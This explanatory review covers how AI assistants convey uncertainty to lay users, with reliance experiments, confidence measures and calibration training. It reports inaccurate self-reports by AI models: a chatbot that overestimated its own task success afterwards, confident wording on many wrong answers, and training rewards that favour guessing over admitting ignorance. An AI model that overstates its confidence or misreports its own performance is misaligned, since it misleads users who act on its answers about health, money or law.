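# How AI Assistants Can Tell Lay Users What They Are Unsure Of: The Evidence on Formats, Reliance and Trust

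## What a statement of uncertainty should achieve, and how experiments measure it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can reply fluently to almost any question. Many people who ask them about health, money or law are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the subject. Some of the replies are wrong, and a lay user often cannot tell which. Designers can have the assistant show doubt with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", a percentage, a label, a highlighted passage or a refusal to answer. Researchers have run experiments on how these signals affect readers, and the results depend a good deal on what the experimenters chose to measure.

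*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people that included two answers to a question about the recommended dose of labetalol, a common drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer starts at 100 mg twice a day and gives 200 to 400 mg twice a day as the usual maintenance dose. The wrong one starts at 500 mg twice a day and allows some patients up to 7,400 mg a day. Both have the same structure and calm tone, and both end by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional. A pharmacist would spot the error at once, but a patient would not have the knowledge to, so the warning has to come from the assistant or from a check somewhere else.

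In May 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI assistant at least once a month, in a study by Warren and colleagues. Half (49.9%) had used a chatbot for research or recommendations in the previous 30 days, and 81% had received at least one answer in that time that they considered false or inaccurate. When asked where it would be important to know that the assistant was not confident, 79% named health, 77% legal matters and 72% financial planning, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. Nearly all (94.7%) said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. They mostly looked things up online or read the sources that the assistant gave. Asking the assistant how confident it was ranked among the least common methods, so people seldom ask about low confidence even though they want to know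 about it.

The errors may also be getting harder to notice. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), assistants may be making things up less often, but their remaining wrong answers are polished and sound very confident. People who rarely see an obvious mistake have less reason to keep checking for less obvious ones.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

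A *confidence signal* is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, made by the model or by a method applied to it. The *format* is how the user sees that estimate: words, a number, a label, a range, a highlight, a disclaimer or a refusal.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Calibration alone can be nearly useless. An assistant that gets 70 of 100 answers right and labels every one "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which 30 are wrong. The user also needs *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination without calibration can mislead users, because if every right answer carried 99% confidence and every wrong one 95%, a statistician with the full record could sort them perfectly, but an ordinary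 reader would act on all of them.

*Trust* is what a user believes or feels about the assistant, including the wish to use it again, while *reliance* is whether the user follows, checks or rejects its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation. In the paper's experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI classifier, and half of them also saw which words had driven its verdict. Average trust was practically the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), but reliance differed. When their own answer was wrong and the advice was correct, people who saw the highlighted words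 switched to the advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group.

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting right advice. These definitions classify each choice by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten and the user cannot tell which answers are wrong. If the assistant does better on average than the user, the user's best option is to follow every answer, as Schemmer and colleagues accept for errors that nobody can detect. Experiments would still count following the wrong answers as overreliance.

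Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how this leads researchers to contradictory conclusions. In some experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the AI too little. But when researchers sort the individual mistakes, they find that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which is usually defined as following the AI too much. The same data can therefore be used to argue that people should follow the AI more or that they should follow it less.

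That leaves *decision quality*, or how good the user's final choice is, measured by correctness or by gains and losses. The patient with the labetalol question cares about this. A format can raise or lower trust, or change how often people agree with the assistant, without improving anyone's final choice.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most experiments on this subject use the *judge-advisor system*, a design from older research on human advice. The participant is the judge, who must decide, and the AI is the advisor. In the one-step version, the participant sees the question and the AI's answer together and then decides. In the two-step version, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Experimenters usually prepare the AI's answers in advance, so that they know which are wrong, and randomly assign participants to different formats. *From Trust to Appropriate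 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used the two-step version, and a few used both.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) is a typical one-step study. The researchers gave 192 Americans without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with a fixed answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw plain answers. The other three groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a red tint on the words the model was least certain about. Participants could click links in the answer or use a search panel on the same screen, and the software logged both. After each question they rated their confidence in the AI's answer and in their own, and at the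 end they rated their trust in the system. The researchers adapted most of these measures from *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an assistant that hedged.

The two-step version allows further measures, because the experimenter knows what the participant thought beforehand. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual set:

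| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice | All answers |
| Switching | Changes of mind towards the advice | Cases where the first answer differed from the advice |
| Accuracy | Correct final answers | All answers |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes from a wrong first answer to correct advice | Cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice |
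| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers that the participant kept | Cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice |

*Agreement* is the simplest of these measures and the easiest to misread. In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, tinting doubtful words red raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but accuracy stayed at about 65%. Participants who saw the tint agreed more often with both correct answers (89% against 83%) and incorrect ones (57% against 52%), and because there were equal numbers of each, the two changes cancelled out. A study would have to report both agreement and accuracy to show that the tint made participants accept the AI's answers more often without making them more accurate.

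Even the split figures don't show whether the AI changed a participant's mind, because someone who ends up agreeing with a correct answer may have known it all along. Researchers ask participants to answer first for this reason. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*, which count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

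Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance need to be read together. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who did not see the highlighted words had a relative self-reliance of 72%, meaning they kept their own answer 72% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group's relative AI reliance was only 30%, so they kept their own answer almost as often, 70% of the time, when they were wrong and the AI was right. This looks like stubbornness, which would give even someone who never read the advice a high relative self-reliance. By contrast, participants who saw the highlighted words switched to correct advice more often (39% of the time) than to wrong advice (31%).

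Professionals can show the same pattern. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions before and after AI advice. In 1,384 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctors switched in 139 (10%). In 569 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 487 (86%) and gave it up in 82. The net gain is 57 correct answers out of roughly 5,350, which matches the reported improvement of about one percentage point.

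Another measure is the rate at which people yield to correct advice divided by the rate at which they yield to wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this ratio for language models. For the dermatologists it is about 0.7, so those who disagreed with the AI were somewhat more likely to yield when it was wrong than when it was right. But another test in the same study found slightly stronger reliance on correct advice than on incorrect advice, so the direction of the result depended on the measure.

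The two-step version has a more basic weakness for lay users, because it assumes that they have a first answer. The patient asks about labetalol because he has none. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer difficult questions about visual details in films. In the first two studies, participants without AI declined 36% and 44% of the time. A design that requires a first answer turns such cases into guesses, then treats each guess as a judgement that the person might defend or abandon. Committing to an answer probably also makes people slower to give it up, so the procedure may partly explain the low rates of switching. The relative measures also exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree at the start, including the troubling ones where the assistant confirms a user's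 mistaken belief.

Letting people decline to answer is itself informative. When participants in those same two studies could consult an AI whose answers were nearly always wrong, they declined only 6% and 3% of the time. In a later study, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked for confidence on a scale up to 100. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Most experiments offer no "I don't know" button, so they cannot detect this effect.

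*Verification*, meaning a check against a source outside the assistant's own text, should be measured separately from agreement, because it can change while agreement does not. Participants who saw the diagram of scored reasoning steps clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with plain answers. They also ran fewer searches, but their agreement with the AI barely changed. A click does not show that the user read or understood the page, and click logs miss checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to a pharmacist. Even careful checking may not lead to correct answers. One participant reported searching carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right.

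Records of real conversations capture people asking their own questions, which laboratory experiments cannot do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify what users wrote next in 489,283 exchanges with deployed assistants. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. But the records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked something up without mentioning it counts as having accepted the answer. The conversations also come from people who shared them publicly or opted in to data collection.

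*Trust scales* are the easiest measure to use but the least closely tied to what people do. Participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from one to seven. Their answers help predict whether people will keep using a product, but are poor evidence of whether they acted correctly on its advice, for example by taking the right dose of a medicine. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

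All of the accuracy-based measures require a correct answer. A question about a drug dose has one, but a question about whether to leave a job or confront a relative may not, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes of personal and moral advice. Many questions about money and law mix facts with preferences.

### What a confidence label is worth

Most of these measures leave out the effort of checking an answer and the harm of being wrong. A hypothetical example shows how much both matter.

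An assistant gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. It labels 60 of them "high" confidence, of which 54 are right, and the other 40 "low", of which 16 are right. Checking an answer costs the user $10 and always reveals the truth. Acting on a wrong answer costs $50.

A user who acts on all 100 answers without checking loses 50 on each of the 30 wrong ones, or 1,500 in total. A user who checks every answer loses 10 per check, or 1,000 in total. A user who checks only the 40 answers labelled "low" loses 400 on checks and another 300 on the six wrong answers labelled "high", or 700 in total.

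The general rule follows from comparing the two options for a single answer. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. Following it costs, on average, (1 − *p*) × loss. Checking it costs a fixed amount. So the user should check when

(1 − *p*) × loss > cost of checking.

If a wrong answer costs 50 and a check costs 10, the user should check any answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. The "high" answers are right 90% of the time, so following one costs 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average, less than the 10 for a check. The "low" answers are right 40% of the time, so following one costs 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, and the user should check them. Without labels, every answer has a 70% chance of being right and following it costs 15 on average, so the user should check them all, for a total of 1,000. A user who understands the labels checks only the "low" answers and expects to pay 700,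 so the labels save that user 300.

A user can check exactly as many answers as the labels recommend and still benefit little if they choose poorly which ones to check. Checking 40 answers at random costs 400 and leaves 60 unchecked, of which 18 on average are wrong, for a total cost of 1,300. Guo and colleagues separate the loss from poor selection from the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. They compute the best payoff a perfectly rational person could get from the available information, the best payoff for a rational person who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did, and the participants' actual payoff. The difference between the first and second payoffs is the loss from relying too much or too little, and the difference between the second and third is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. In their framework, people choose between their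 own judgement and the AI's and cannot check answers, but the same method applies here. The random checker loses 600 through poor selection, and a user who ignores the labels and checks everything loses 300 through excess caution.

Now raise the loss from a wrong answer to 500, which is closer to the spirit of a drug overdose:

| What the user does | Total cost if an error costs 50 | Total cost if an error costs 500 |
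|---|---:|---:|
| Follows every answer | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Checks every answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks only the "low" answers | 700 | 3,400 |
| Checks 40 answers at random | 1,300 | 9,400 |

The labels are as accurate as before, but using them to save effort is now a mistake. Checking everything costs 1,000, while trusting the "high" answers brings the total to 3,400. Under the rule, the user should now check any answer with less than a 98% chance of being right, and "high" answers have a 90% chance. To be useful here, the assistant would need a category of answers that are right more than 98% of the time. A user who gets used to trusting "high" answers about recipes can be harmed by doing the same with medical questions.

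The other change is to remove the option of checking. Suppose the user must act at once and would guess right 35% of the time, on the "low" questions as on the rest. The "low" answers are right 40% of the time, so the user should still follow them, since switching to guesses would replace 24 errors with 26. The user should follow the "high" answers too, so the labels don't change any decision. A label that lowers a user's confidence without offering a better course of action only adds worry. The labels would change the decision for someone who could guess right more than 40% of the time on the "low" questions, or who could put the decision off. Users can often wait until morning to ask a pharmacist, for example, and an assistant can tell them so.

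The rule optimistically assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If a check exposes a wrong answer only a fraction *q* of the time, and never leads the user to reject a right one, the left side of the rule becomes *q* × (1 − *p*) × loss. In the original example, a "low" answer is then worth checking only if *q* is above one third. In some fields, lay users who face broken links and unfamiliar terminology may not catch wrong answers much more often than that, and a better source helps them more than a better label.

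People seem to weigh the stakes in roughly this way. In the YouGov survey, 39% gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this with money. In some groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" paid nothing, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. With money at stake, participants consulted the AI less (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, in the first study with payments) and answered correctly more often (17% instead of 10%). But with only 17% of their answers correct, they should have declined most questions, and they declined 2%.

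### Common limits of the experiments

Wrong answers are far more frequent in these experiments than in ordinary use. Villavicencio and colleagues made half of the answers wrong. The classifier in the hotel-review study was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected its successes and failures in equal numbers, so the advice participants saw was right half the time. The high error rate is useful because if an assistant erred on 5% of questions and each participant answered eight, about two thirds of participants would never see an error, and the experimenters would learn very little about overreliance.

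Overall accuracy in an experiment is a poor guide to overall accuracy in use if the AI's error rate differs between the two. For example, a warning might make people 10 percentage points less likely to follow any answer, right or wrong, on questions with two options. If half the answers are wrong, the harm and the benefit cancel and accuracy does not change. If 90% of the answers are right, the same warning lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points. Results reported separately for right and wrong answers apply better to real use, because readers can reweight them for a different error rate. But reweighting assumes that people respond to a warning in the same way when errors are rare, which is doubtful because people who see few errors have less reason to look for them.

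The participants are mostly people who take online studies for pay. Raees and Papangelis found lay users or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 experiments and count this as a weakness, because many of the tasks are normally done by professionals. That objection matters less for advice meant for lay users, but these participants may not be typical of lay users. Villavicencio and colleagues admitted only people with a university degree, experience with language models and some familiarity with data analysis, and then excluded 83 of 275 recruits, mostly for failing screening or attention checks. People who struggle with percentages or with English are rare in such a sample.

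Participants also have nothing at stake in the answer beyond, in some studies, a few cents. In the medical experiments, the researchers chose the questions, and no participant had to take a drug based on the answer. Payments noticeably changed behaviour in the film experiments, which suggests that studies without stakes overstate how readily people would follow an assistant on a matter of their own. It is hard to say by how much, because 10 cents is a far smaller stake than a possible hospital admission. A frightened patient might check more carefully than a paid participant, or might accept the first clear answer.

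Finally, nearly all of these experiments take place in a single session. The medical experiment of Villavicencio and colleagues took 24 minutes on average, with eight fixed answers and no follow-up questions. A participant who sees eight answers and never learns which were right cannot check whether the assistant's "high" confidence is justified, whereas someone who uses the same assistant for a year can, at least when the truth later becomes known.

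## Where the confidence signal comes from and how much of it reaches the user

The worked example took its "high" and "low" labels as given. A real assistant has to produce them without a list of correct answers, then show them to the user. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce them. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 of these on medical consultations and sorts them into three families: reading probabilities inside the model, asking the model how confident it is, and comparing repeated answers to the same question.

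### Three ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a program can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the letters get 0.45, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09, the model answers A with a confidence of 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or 50%.

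These token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies usually hide them from outside developers. They also work less well for free text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" mean the same thing, but the probability is split among them, so the model can look uncertain about the fact when only the phrasing is uncertain. A variant called *P(True)* avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, prompting it to say whether the answer is true or false, and reading the probability of "true".

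Anyone can ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical wording, "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", and requests a number from 0 to 100. This takes one short extra request and works with any model. But the reply is also generated text, and nothing ties it to the token probabilities or to the model's past record. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes an extreme case from research published in 2025 by Trent Cash and colleagues, who tested successive chatbots over two years. A version of Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

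The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one with a nearly identical name. A lay reader who saw either answer alone would have no reason to doubt it.

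Their method collects ten answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A high value suggests that the model's answer is arbitrary.

Measuring agreement doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the operator pays for ten answers instead of one, plus the comparisons between them. Long answers cost even more to check. For short biographies written by GPT-4 in 2023, Farquhar and colleagues had to split each one into separate claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to every question. The grouping can also go wrong, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers.

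The more serious failure is an error that the model makes every time. If its training data contained a common misconception, the model may repeat it in all ten answers, and the entropy will then be zero. Popular myths about medicines or taxes are errors of this kind, and a lay user is likely to believe them as well.

### Calibration error and AUC

Two numbers summarise how good a confidence signal is, and the worked example can illustrate both. In that example, 54 of the 60 "high" answers and 16 of the 40 "low" answers were right. Suppose the assistant had shown 95% instead of "high" and 60% instead of "low".

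*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

In the example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, an average gap of 11 percentage points. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so readers can't tell from it alone whether an assistant is overconfident or underconfident.

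*AUC* (area under the curve, also written AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer is labelled "high" and the wrong one "low". In another 708, both answers have the same label, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUC is (1,296 + 354) ÷ 2,100, or 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

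If the designer changes the displayed numbers to 90% and 40%, the calibration error falls to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.79. Because poor discrimination requires a better signal, poor calibration is easier to fix, at least where someone has a record of similar answers and knows which were right.

The invented assistant is fairly realistic. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of tasks and open models from 2023. Agreement among repeated answers gave an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True). In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results for factual questions and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

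That is too low for an assistant to eliminate its errors by withholding low-confidence answers without also losing many right ones. If the assistant in the example withheld all its "low" answers, its error rate would fall from 30% to 10%, but users would lose 16 of the 70 right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a stricter target, with a model that starts with 25% errors and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. At an AUC of 0.71, the model must withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 it still withholds about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

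The same trade-off appears in real models. Yona and colleagues compared leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 test of obscure facts. Most rarely declined a question and made many errors, while those with fewer errors achieved this by withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues conclude that assistants should give doubtful answers with a hedge instead of suppressing them. This keeps the right answers available but also leaves the wrong ones for the reader to judge.

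Studies disagree about which method works best. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared methods on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges in the text, then stated numbers. All the methods were better calibrated in English than in the other languages. Multiple choice suits token probabilities, though, because each answer is a single letter. On open questions, Tao and colleagues found that agreement did best on average.

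The ranking changes from model to model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Tao and colleagues found that the numbers stated by GPT-5 (2025) had an AUC of 0.72, while its hedges reached 0.53 even when the prompt asked for them. For Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), stated numbers had an AUC of 0.49 and hedges 0.82. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can reverse a comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence, even for the same answers. A company that wants to show users how confident its model is would have to test the methods on that model and on its own kind of question.

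### How much of the signal readers pick up

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the confidence signal reaches a person who reads the model's answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025, according to the team's university, UC Irvine (2025). The 301 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's own confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

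GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o (2024) answered trivia questions. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave the answer letters for multiple choice, and by P(True) for trivia. They picked questions spread across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. In the larger pool of trivia questions the researchers sampled from, the small GPT-4o was right 85% of the time.

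In the first set of experiments, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table shows the AUC, with the calibration error in brackets. Its last column comes from a second set of experiments.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers of default explanations | Readers of wording matched to confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.15) |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.29) | 0.65 (0.23) |
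| GPT-4o | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.17) | 0.69 (0.11) |

Readers of the default explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If an AUC of 0.5 counts as no signal, they recovered between a third and two fifths of the signal in the model's own confidence. This estimate is crude because some of their success may have come from their own knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by believing the models too much. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting wrong answers.

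The second set of experiments had 179 participants and varied the explanations. The models wrote versions that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each came as a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement of about nine words with no reasons. Participants rated answers as less likely to be correct when they expressed more doubt. They also rated answers with longer explanations as more likely to be correct, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. An assistant that answers a medical question in several paragraphs may therefore seem more credible simply because its answer is long.

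Steyvers and colleagues tested whether better wording would help by linking the phrases to the model's confidence. Their rule for GPT-3.5 was to use "not sure" at a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Both gaps between model and reader narrowed (last column of the table), and readers now recovered roughly three fifths to three quarters of the signal.

However, no participant used an assistant that worked this way. In the experiment, an answer in which the model had 95% confidence was about as likely to begin "I am not sure" as "I am sure". The researchers simulated the matching afterwards by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on those same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, so the gain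 over default explanations (0.59) was little more than half as large. A live test could turn out better if people paid more attention to hedges once they noticed that the hedges matched the model's confidence, or worse if people tired of them.

The matching also didn't make participants' answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. With PaLM 2, they were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases.

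Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they had no knowledge of their own to replace them with. This is the case in the worked example where labels change no decision because the user cannot check anything. The result is therefore weak evidence about someone who reads a doubtful answer about a drug and can call a pharmacist.

### Why assistants express so little doubt

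A model's text could in principle convey any usable confidence signal in its internals. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families between June and November 2023 and found that only 5% of answers to a plain prompt expressed any confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked for such expressions, the share rose to 65%, but the models used confident phrases more often than hedges, and 47% of the answers with confident phrases were wrong.

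Zhou and colleagues trace much of this to preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Before this stage, the models used more hedges than confident phrases, but this reversed afterwards.

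The researchers also gave an open-source reward model short answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with a confident phrase 0.82, and answers with a hedge −1.86. The bias was milder in the human comparisons used to train the model, where raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Raters had no special liking for "I'm certain" either; they preferred plain statements, which readers tend to take as a sign of confidence. A mild preference among raters can still have a large effect, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest.

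Training that uses no human raters can have a similar effect. Developers improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems with known solutions and rewarding correct answers. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, a reward that depends only on correctness encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model would do better to say "I don't know." Public tests that report only the percentage of right answers also score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know," so a developer who wants a high rank has a reason to train the model to guess.

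Steyvers and colleagues suggest a further cause, which they did not test. Once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, so an explanation that follows the answer will tend to argue for it. If they are right, part of the problem comes from writing the answer before the explanation, and preference training would not be the only thing to fix.

The evidence is less clear on whether later training also damages the signal itself. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that it makes models more overconfident. Terranova and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions. After training, token probabilities and agreement were less well calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence was better calibrated. Losing some calibration for better separation may be a good trade for users,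 since calibration is the part that a designer can correct afterwards.

### Making the wording follow the signal

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to hedge when it is uncertain. Tao and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with models from 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4, the instruction raised the AUC of its wording from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut the calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. It had almost no effect on GPT-5, whose AUC went from 0.50 to 0.53. Because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when computing the AUC, some of Claude's improvement may come from extra refusals instead of better hedges.

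Giving GPT-5 more time to reason improved its hedges in the same study. But Yona and colleagues cite other work in which longer reasoning led models to make up more facts and to answer more often when they should have declined.

Telling a model to hedge also does not ensure that it uses a phrase to mean the same thing each time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They let each model have its own vocabulary, so "perhaps" could mean high confidence as long as it did so consistently. For each phrase, they averaged the agreement among the model's repeated answers when it used that phrase, then used that average to predict the model's confidence on new questions.

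With GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on questions of the same kind and by 26 points on questions of another kind. The errors were smaller with Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), at 8 and 12 points, but partly because the confidence behind its phrases varied so little, which left less room for error. A user who has learned from experience what an assistant's "probably" means on one subject may be misled by it on another.

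Other researchers change the model itself. Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each training question ten times, converted the agreement among its answers into one of five confidence levels, and trained the model on sentences that expressed that level. On questions people had typed into Google, the AUC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 without any special prompt. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the calibration error stayed above 0.75, so the model was still far too confident about hard questions.

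Another approach, *RL-ARC* (2026), adds a penalty to the reward based on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90%, its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If it states 30%, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, the lowest possible, so the model can no longer gain by overstating its confidence. The method needs questions with known answers, which are easier to find in mathematics than in family law.

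A general assistant needs such training to carry over to new kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. With confidence averaged over repeated answers, the method cut calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuned model's error on unfamiliar questions was therefore about as large as the original model's error on familiar ones.

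In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead aimed to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence, which they estimated from agreement among repeated answers. The model attaches a confidence number to each sentence and earns a higher reward the closer the numbers are to that estimate. The better responses get extra weight if the model also correctly predicted how well its numbers would match. A separate model then rewrites the text with hedges that fit the numbers.

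On a scale where 1 means a model's expressed confidence perfectly matches its actual confidence, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 across ten sets of questions, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. After the training and rewriting, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) from 0.60 to 0.82. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but the comparison shows that far smaller models can express their confidence more faithfully than much more capable ones.

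A faithful model can still be wrong. After training, Llama gave the right answer only 41% of the time on average. Its wording reflects how likely it is to repeat an answer, so it will still state a mistake confidently if it makes that mistake every time. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. If an assistant always gave the same wrong starting dose for labetalol, a perfectly faithful version would state that dose without hedging.

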